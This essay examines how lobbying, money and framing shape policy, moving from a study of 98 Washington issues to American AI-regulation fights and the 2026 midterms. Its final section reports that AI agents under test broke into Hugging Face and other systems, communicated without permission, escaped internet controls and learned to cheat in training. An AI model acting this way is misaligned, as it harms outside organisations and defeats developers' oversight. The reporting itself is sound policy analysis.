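One dispute comes close to the same-idea test. Unions had argued for many years for rules to protect workers in physically demanding jobs. The Clinton administration issued the rules after the November 2000 election, and the Republican Congress revoked them shortly after Bush took office. The arguments had not changed, but control of the government had. Overall, though, the team found that elections mattered less than they had expected.

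The dispute over AIDS drugs also depended on who held office. After Congress dropped the proposal from a trade bill, Clinton put it into effect by executive order, even though the richer side opposed it.

Banks had tried for decades to stop credit unions, which are non-profit lenders, from taking on more customers. One of their lobbyists blamed the banks' failure on the public image of credit unions, which he compared to the Bailey Building and Loan in *It's a Wonderful Life*. The banks tried to persuade the public and then newspaper editorial boards, without success, "because no one wants to tax mom and pop." So an established story probably helped to defeat a very rich industry. But the credit unions also had a federal agency whose main job was to keep them in business, so we can't tell how much their image mattered.

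These results suggest that power matters more than persuasion, but that power comes from holding office, and officeholders have beliefs. A congressional aide said her boss had taken the lead on one issue because "it's right within her value system". Schuman and Mollet in France also acted on their beliefs.

### What the sample leaves out

The team studied one country over a few years and finished their interviews before super PACs existed. AI companies and others can now use these committees to spend unlimited sums on elections. The team measured the overall wealth and lobbying budgets of the organisations on each side, not what each spent on the issue, so a rich ally that did little work counted in full.

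The study has little evidence on how an issue gets its first frame. On 67 of the 98 issues, people had been lobbying for some time before the research began, and the terms of debate were already familiar. Hay's claims are mostly about the early days of a crisis, when several accounts are still competing, so a count of later reframings can't test them. Four years is also too short to catch a slow change. The study's example is the death penalty, where DNA tests overturned more and more convictions and press coverage gradually came to focus on innocent prisoners.

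A side defending the status quo won completely if nothing happened, which was the outcome on 58 issues. Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues (2008) found in *Advocacy Behavior and Conflict Expansion in Policy Debates* that defenders could also do less work. Nearly half of the defending sides used only negative arguments, because raising doubts about a proposal was enough. Challengers also had to make a positive case, and were twice as likely to draft legislation. The challengers' results, not the overall success rates, are therefore the relevant guide for anyone who wants a measure adopted.

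The sample excludes defenders who felt so safe that they did nothing, and these are the cases where one would expect to find structural power. The 98 issues can show that lobbying budgets buy less than most people think, but not how much influence business has without lobbying.

In its review, the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, read the same numbers more optimistically. It suggested that a 40 per cent rate of change over four years could look high, and that over a longer period the headline might have been "Lobbying Often Yields Something". That seems fair, although some of the change came from presidents who would have acted without the lobbyists.

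Members of the team have since returned to the data. *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015) compared how business and other groups fared against different kinds of opponent. Good Authority, a political science site, describes cases with no opponent. Business secured funding for the army's CH-47 helicopters, which the army needed anyway. Citizen groups seeking changes to the criminal justice system also met no organised opposition, but they lacked the support to get much done. Business can also afford to pursue many goals at once, which a table of wins and losses on single issues doesn't capture. In a conference paper, *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues revisit all 98 issues to ask whether the winners are still the winners and whether business has gained on citizen groups. Two decades should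 be long enough to catch the slow reframings that the original study missed.

### Allies who use the same argument

European evidence suggests that framing can work when allies do it together. Baumgartner and Mahoney (2007) had already distinguished the frame one lobbyist uses from the definition of an issue that everyone involved comes to share. They argued that politics would have little structure if individual lobbyists could change the shared definition at will.

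Junk and Rasmussen (2018), in *Framing by the Flock*, studied lobbying in the news on 50 policy issues in five European countries. They grouped advocates into camps that wanted the same outcome and recorded which aspects of the issue each advocate stressed. They found that an advocate's success depended on whether the camp spoke with "one voice" and whether its frame beat the opposing camp's, not on the advocate's own choice of frame. In *Framing and lobbying success* (2018), a summary for a general audience, they call the effect on a lobbyist's chances substantial.

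This is compatible with the American results, because Berry and colleagues asked whether the terms of a debate changed over time, while Junk and Rasmussen asked whether advocates did better when their allies used the same terms. A camp could repeat one argument for years and do well by the European measure without changing the terms of the debate.

The shared frame may not have caused the success. Camps may find it easy to agree on a message when their case is strong or their interests coincide, and either could help them win whatever they said. A materialist would add that a united camp is already a coalition, and that the common message may just be a sign of its strength. The comparison is still useful to a strategist because it suggests that a clever frame does little for a group that uses it alone.

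Larger sides in the Washington fights did only slightly better than smaller ones, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The variety of allies may have mattered more. Drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually fought over prices, lobbied together and won public money to buy drugs for uninsured patients. The companies paid $5,000 each towards the campaign and the activist groups $500 each. In the campaign for less sulphur in petrol, environmental groups and car makers had a strong scientific report that the opposing oil refiners struggled to answer, and the government cut the permitted sulphur by 90 per cent. But the campaign against the telephone tax was as diverse as either, and it failed.

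Diversity within coalitions also helps to explain why money seemed to matter so little. A group's wealth was only weakly correlated with that of its allies (0.05 to 0.31). When a rich company and a poor charity lobby on the same side, they get the same outcome, so the wealth of individual groups can't predict much about who wins.

A frame can also bring such allies together, as Blyth would expect. *Raising complex public health challenges on local government agendas*, a Norwegian case study, describes a town that wanted to help young people who were neither working nor studying. Local businesses got involved once people described the problem as a shortage of future workers. The businesses presumably already knew they needed staff, so this description may have shown them how an existing interest applied to a new problem. Blaming the system rather than the young people helped different groups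 agree on what was wrong, so the study calls that frame a "coalition magnet".

### When an issue becomes prominent

Most of the 98 issues got little public attention, whereas a crisis gets a lot. The team sorted the issues by how much attention they received from the media and government.

| Outcome after four years | Low | Moderate | High | Very high | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | 23 | 12 | 3 | 58 |
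| Modest change | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| Significant change | 7 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 27 |
| Total | 29 | 35 | 27 | 7 | 98 |

Policy changed on 33 per cent of the issues in the two less prominent groups and on 56 per cent of those in the two more prominent groups. However, the team found no statistically reliable relationship between prominence and policy change across the whole table. The prospect of change may also attract attention, since reporters cover bills that are likely to pass. The four very prominent issues with significant change were trade with China, prescription drugs for the elderly, a school reform law and a farm bill, and three of them were major presidential initiatives.

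Prominence would help challengers most when their problem is inattention. More than a third of the challenging sides said that inattention or a lack of support had hurt them, compared with 17 per cent of defenders. A crisis can end inattention in a day, but it also alerts opponents. Richer sides tended to be active on more prominent issues, and where one side had large resources, the other usually did too. A measure that failed for lack of interest therefore has a better chance after a disaster than one that failed because a strong industry opposed it, unless the disaster also weakens the industry.

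A shift in attention can change an outcome without any new argument. Berry and colleagues cite an example from the political scientist Bryan Jones. The House of Representatives endorsed a giant particle accelerator in 1991 and voted against it a year later. Its members had much the same preferences, but they had started to worry more about the budget deficit, so an old objection to the cost mattered more to them. When petrol prices soared in 2006, liberals in Congress repeated their familiar complaints about tax breaks for oil companies and won some modest victories. This is close to Friedman's advice about having ideas ready, although people could understand these ideas without a crisis.

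The team could visit Washington only for a month or two at a time, so their interviews ran from 1999 to 2002 and spanned the attacks of 11 September 2001. Even a shock of that size left the terms of debate unchanged on nearly all the issues in the sample, most of which had nothing to do with terrorism. Lobbyists did try to connect their issues to the attacks. A trade association for makers of road signs asked for more federal money, arguing that Americans would need better signs to avoid traffic jams after the next attack.

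## American AI laws and the 2026 elections

Congress has passed no general law on the safety of advanced AI, so most American rules come from the states. Since 2024 several legislatures have considered bills on frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The industry has campaigned for federal pre-emption, a national law that would override state ones. Supporters and opponents of pre-emption spent heavily on the elections of November 2026, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress.

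No single shock like the panic of 2008 set off these fights. But many of the same people fought over similar proposals several times in three years, so we can see which parts survived and whose consent they needed.

| Measure and outcome | Main backers | Main opponents | Main argument | What sponsors gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California: veto, September 2024 | State senator Scott Wiener, AI safety groups, the actors' union, Elon Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investors Andreessen Horowitz, Nancy Pelosi | Against: a rule based on a model's size misses the real risks | A new regulator and some powers to sue before any harm |
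| Ten-year ban on state AI laws: Senate removed it, July 2025 | Senator Ted Cruz, the Trump administration, large technology firms | State attorneys general, Republican governors, child-safety groups, musicians | Against: Congress would cancel protections without replacing them | Half the length, and several exemptions |
| SB 53, California: law, September 2025 | Wiener, Anthropic, safety groups | Technology trade associations | For: companies should publish their safety plans and keep to them | Liability for disasters, shutdown controls, outside audits |
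| RAISE Act, New York: law, December 2025 | Assemblyman Alex Bores, safety groups | Trade associations, investors | For: states must act because Congress has not | A ban on releasing unsafe models, and most of the fines |
| FRONTIER Act, US House: pending, December 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Some safety groups and state legislators | For: one national standard for the largest developers | Much of the override of state law, in Trahan's latest version |

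### From veto to law in California

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. California's attorney general could have sued a company whose model caused a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, supported the bill. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked for amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

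In his veto message Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He accepted much of the story behind the bill but still refused to sign it. He objected that a small specialised model could be as dangerous as an expensive one. He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which suggests he was thinking about their structural power.

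Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. The group's report recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, and Wiener built SB 53 around that advice. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must now publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

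The timing test supports the coalition explanation. The bill's author, the governor and the feared disaster were the same in both years, but the second bill asked for much less. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had also signed a European code of practice with similar duties in the summer of 2025, so the Californian duties cost them little extra. A constructivist can reply, probably correctly, that the academics redefined the problem from dangerous products to hidden information, and that this gave Newsom a bill he could defend. But the new definition was also the cheapest one for the companies.

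### Ninety-nine votes against a moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. Child-safety groups feared the ban would block state laws on chatbots and social media, and musicians feared it would block a Tennessee law against imitating their voices.

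Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted some of these laws. She abandoned the deal a day later, and on 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, since Cruz voted to remove his own measure once he had clearly lost. The vote was still the industry's worst defeat of the period, and it looks like the work of a coalition whose members had separate reasons. A governor defending his state's authority and a songwriter defending her voice did not need a common theory of AI, but they agreed on one short argument, that Congress was offering nothing to replace the laws it would cancel. That argument was useful because each group could make it whatever its own worry was. A narrative about loss of control of AI would have suited far fewer of them.

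### New York and the states after it

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, on condition that legislators rewrite much of it to match California's law. The rewrite removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines from $30 million to $3 million. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and added an office to oversee developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version, although they wanted a federal law.

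As in California, the bill had to satisfy the governor, and she removed the provisions that companies disliked most. She signed it despite federal pressure, a few days after Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, had a bill that would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House pressed him to drop the bill and that he withdrew it. He then won his race for the state Senate while attacking the AI industry's political money. His views evidently did not hurt him with voters, but White House pressure had already stopped the bill.

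The state campaign continued in 2026 with SB 315 in Illinois and further laws in California in September. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont's opposition had defeated AI bills in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 he signed SB 5, a broad AI law, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

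Colorado, by contrast, weakened its 2024 law on automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over the law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notifying people. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complains that the new version removes important safety and testing requirements. Pressure from local businesses also contributed to the change, having already led legislators to postpone the original law.

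### Pre-emption without a statute

After the 99–1 vote, Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws and were circulating new language by November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress left it out of the annual defence bill, and on 11 December Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a team of lawyers to sue over state AI laws. The order also withheld part of the federal broadband money from any state whose AI rules the administration considered "onerous". In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal regulation would override laws such as Colorado's original one where the two conflicted. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the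 power to override a state law.

None of these measures is a statute. The bill closest to becoming one is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it would bar new state obligations on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

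The bill exempts protections for minors, rules for businesses that use AI, laws that apply to everyone, and states' own purchasing. Exempting protections for minors addresses one of the main complaints against the 2025 moratorium, so the sponsors seem to have learned which opponents defeated Cruz's proposal.

On 19 November, just over two weeks after the elections, Trahan published an outline of a different bill. Her new version has "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build better AI, according to Politico reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

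This change supports the power explanation about as clearly as anything in this sequence. The arguments for stronger state laws were the same in July as in November, and Trahan had heard them. Between those months, her party won the House, where it will have at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173, and she no longer needed Obernolte's consent to get a bill through.

A wider group now supports some federal role. On 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress to handle national and international risks and leave states to govern how people use AI. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* describes its recommendations as bipartisan. At a conference on 1 December, CCIA's president Matt Schruers said that the industry wanted a harmonised national approach, not pre-emption "for its own sake". Fiefia objected even to a temporary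 override, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### Two networks of money

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025, wanted light national regulation that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave the network $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First.

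Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit, Public First Action, saying that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". Anthropic stipulated that the money must not go to elections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million.

The figures below come mainly from a report that NDTV Profit carried in the week of the vote.

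| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |
| The Bores primary | about $8 million against him | about $15 million for him |

These totals are larger than the $79 million in spending on House and Senate races that Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted. Some of the difference is probably spending on other races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship.

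The largest fight was the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. Leading the Future had chosen Bores as its first target because of the RAISE Act, and he lost. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe him as "buried by Big Tech's coffers", but his supporters in the industry outspent his opponents by nearly two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, was a former aide to the retiring congressman. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, notes that he too campaigned on AI safety, and his views on the subject were not very different from Bores's. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Leading the Future had not celebrated the result, and that he thought the group knew it was not responsible.

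The race may have hurt Leading the Future more than it helped. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. In October the network's only named Democratic donor, the investor Ron Conway, said he would give no more. In July the network still had $31 million available for the autumn, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and it finished with just over $20 million unspent.

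### What the win rates leave out

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of the time and Public First's 59 per cent, but neither figure measures influence. Suppose a group backs 48 candidates and, without its help, 40 of them would each have a 95 per cent chance of winning and the other eight a 50 per cent chance. The group can expect 42 winners even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, and 41 won.

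The AI super PACs mostly chose safe seats. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The two super PAC networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million into the Bores race.

Counting seats also gives a small sum spent on a safe race the same weight as a large sum spent on a lost one. On election night, Molly White's *Election results* assessed the crypto and AI industries' earlier spending on primaries for 88 seats. The industries got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91 per cent), but 28 per cent of the money had gone to the losing side.

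The national swing distorts the figures further. Most Republicans in close races whom either network backed lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Endorsing stricter AI rules didn't save Public First's Republicans. Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The nickname may have helped Andrews, but Democrats were winning nearly everywhere that year.

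Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from win rates. Newsweek had rated every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were boosters. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how many House Republicans were boosters to begin with. If most were, a swing against the party would have removed mostly boosters whatever voters thought about AI. Newsweek's ratings show the two parties close together on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and far apart only on data centres.

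A defender of Leading the Future could say that it gave to safe candidates to gain influence, not to win races. The network told reporters that primaries let it shape how future members think about AI, and a member who was certain to win may still listen to a donor. That argument is reasonable, and what the members do will test it. Donalds came out in favour of state AI rules after accepting the network's help. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of the main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta of California stressed American competitiveness, as the network would want, but he may already have held that view.

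The elections put some advocates of AI laws in Congress. Wiener won the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, won a seat in that state. Public First had supported both. The San Francisco seat is safely Democratic, so Public First's money could only have influenced which Democrat won it.

### Electricity bills and loss of control

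About six in ten voters told the AP Voter Poll that AI would do more to hurt society than help it, and about a quarter called AI "crucial" to their vote, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). In the same survey, about nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor in their vote. Asked to choose the most important issue, about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). AI helped the Democrats at most marginally in an election about prices and Trump.

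Data centres were the part of AI that voters could see. In NBC's exit poll, 23 per cent called them crucial to their vote, 33 per cent called them a major factor, and 76 per cent said they would oppose one in their community (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who campaigned against the centres won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But in CBS News' own exit poll, most Republicans also opposed having one nearby and still voted Republican (*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

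TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August poll of 1,000 adults, 65 per cent of whom opposed local data centres. Asked for reasons in their own words, 28 per cent of respondents cited the environment, 15 per cent noise and other harm to their quality of life, and 10 per cent higher utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry, a category that would include fear of people losing control of AI systems as well as complaints about billionaires and chatbots.

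The survey researchers also found that opponents of data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. This is some evidence that the issue influenced votes, but people may instead have taken their view of data centres from the candidates they already preferred.

The two kinds of concern overlap. In the CBS poll, people who thought AI would do more harm than good also tended to oppose data centres. A September poll by AP and NORC, reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), had already found growing worry about AI's environmental effects. NDTV Profit links the year's change in opinion to data centres and a series of AI-enabled hacks. Some candidates also talked about catastrophe. Jon Ossoff, who kept his Senate seat in Georgia, spoke of tech titans who "build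 bunkers" while warning that their products could cause human extinction.

But the remedies are different. A resident worried about her water supply wants fewer data centres, and outside audits of a model's behaviour wouldn't help her. Carson told Politico that AI safety's appeal to voters would be a test for politicians in 2028, and that Graham's defeat showed that being "pro-data center can't help you." The claim about data centres is plausible, but it doesn't establish the claim about AI safety. His own network doesn't oppose building AI, since it was largely created by people who build it.

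### Rules that companies could live with

An interest-based reading of these three years starts with the duties legislators removed, which would have cost developers the most: liability for disasters, the ability to shut models down, audits, and a ban on releasing unsafe models. The remaining rules mainly require developers to publish plans and report incidents, which the largest companies were already doing or had promised to do. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, both networks accept some guardrails and differ most over pre-emption. On this reading, the industry accepted the rules that would cost it little and then fought over who would write them.

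The interest-based reading explains the content of SB 53 and the RAISE Act well. It has more trouble explaining the 99–1 vote, which went against what the companies badly wanted, and Anthropic's behavior. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the same kind of product and need the same chips and investors, so they are about as good a pair for the same-interest test as one is likely to find in politics. Yet Anthropic half-supported SB 1047 while OpenAI opposed it, and Anthropic later funded the opponents of a network that OpenAI's president had funded.

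A materialist would answer that Anthropic markets its caution to business customers and already has the staff to comply, so rules hurt its rivals more. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why some OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's donations, when many of them presumably hold shares in the company whose freedom he was defending.

On the ideas-based reading, public unease made the industry's original request embarrassing to support. In 2025 the industry wanted ten years without any state AI laws. By mid-2026 the leading bill offered three years without state laws on three subjects, and by November it offered no protection from stricter state laws. The industry's advertising also fits this reading, since a lobby that believed voters liked AI would have mentioned it. When Leading the Future's Republican arm promoted a candidate in Texas, The Texas Tribune (2026) found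 that the ad never explicitly mentioned AI, only technology investment to "defeat China". Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Politico after the elections that the China argument "did not resonate at all" where it needed to.

Texas is a good test of the two readings because its government had strong material reasons to welcome data centres. Governor Greg Abbott had said that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. Structural power did not prevent that announcement, which supports the ideas-based reading. However, Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that the state was still issuing some permits afterwards, and the state shut down its automatic permit system only after that finding. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause "in name only" and beat him.

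Public opinion seems to have limited what politicians could be seen to support and left the details to the people whose agreement was needed. For a federal law, that is now a small group. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the elections that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The Democrats will have 56 seats, so they need at least four Republican votes and then Trump's signature. Trump and the leading companies prefer the voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September. If nothing passes, the state laws stay in force, and Fiefia plans to bring back his bill in Utah's next session.

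## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and the agreements that followed

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and five days later OpenAI said that its models were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems during tests, and Meta has also reported a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The crisis may not be over, since VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia later accused an OpenAI agent of breaching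 a government health data portal.

### Three explanations

The companies, their investigators and their critics have blamed faulty test security, agents that exceeded their instructions, and the pace of competition. Each would need a different remedy. A company can repair its own test security. If the agents can't be trusted, someone has to find out what went wrong in their training, and perhaps keep them out of use until then. If competition is to blame, no company can solve the problem alone, and governments have to help companies slow down together.

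OpenAI blamed both its security and its agents in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had not applied the safeguards it used on its public products to these tests. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents communicating without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not understand the significance of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed warnings. OpenAI also concluded that training had reinforced cheating and that the agents were misaligned, meaning they pursued aims their developers had not intended.

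Researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and described agents joining in although they recognised it was outside their tasks. Stronger security would not have changed what those agents were willing to do, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. But OpenAI found in later tests that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's instructions and software. So the agents' conduct depended heavily on safeguards that OpenAI had left out.

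According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic said its own first cases happened during misconfigured evaluations, an explanation that attributes them to test security. It said something different about the industry as a whole, and asked for tools to slow the pace of development.

The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) also begins with competition, describing laboratories racing to build more powerful systems, and then calls the break-ins a "warning shot". OpenAI used the same phrase. So did Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, who wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that this warning "might be the last one we get". They did not agree on a remedy. OpenAI promised to spend more on safeguards, while METR wanted companies to log such incidents and let outsiders investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After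 Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Like Schmidt's "European army", the phrase meant different things to the people who used it.

A materialist will notice that most of these explanations suit the people who offer them. Legislators who had AI laws to defend concluded that such laws were needed, as a group that investigates AI systems did about investigations. OpenAI is a partial exception because it admitted that the agents had misbehaved, though a company that sells agents would presumably prefer to blame a badly built test. It may have had little choice, since METR and Redwood had read more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts and published their findings on the same day.

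### From a letter to an accord

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The letter warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and it doesn't mention the break-ins.

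Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories and said that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. A count on the first evening put the share of staff who had signed at 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google.

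Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the employees' letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape its language and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The wording was deliberately loose. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that readers would take "address emerging risks" to mean the recent security failures, while signatories might mean the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but defends it because it let people who disagreed about the danger all sign. The signatories agreed that competition was the problem, as Blyth would expect of allies, but left open how bad the result might be.

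The laboratories also paused some of their work. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for the attack and, for two weeks, stopped one type of training on models it planned to release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, on 3 September. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. When another OpenAI agent got past internet controls on 20 September, the company said it would stop training and testing its most capable models with tools until it had better safeguards.

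These pauses seem to conflict with the claim that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. But they were short, and OpenAI had selfish reasons for them. Its agents had also gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters, and a company would want them out whatever it believed about existential risk.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had been missing from the employees' letter, posted "Dario is right".

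On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence", with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* lists four commitments: internal controls on models, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The controls should include measures to stop models hacking into other systems. At the signing Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", and none of the four commitments limits the pace of development.

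The accord creates no legal duties. It says that turning its commitments into law "may make sense" over time, while Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so a company can apparently choose its own auditor and help design its own tests.

### Washington and Beijing

Four days earlier, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China had announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for discussing incidents. Before the visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides were discussing out-of-control agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). The announcement didn't specify which agencies would run the channel or which incidents it would cover. It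 also gave no starting date and didn't specify what information each side would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026).

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. But he thought both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold. The United States has no such federal requirement. California and New York require companies to report to the state, and reports under the accord go to company boards. The US government could therefore promise to warn China about incidents that American companies are not required to report to it.

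Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

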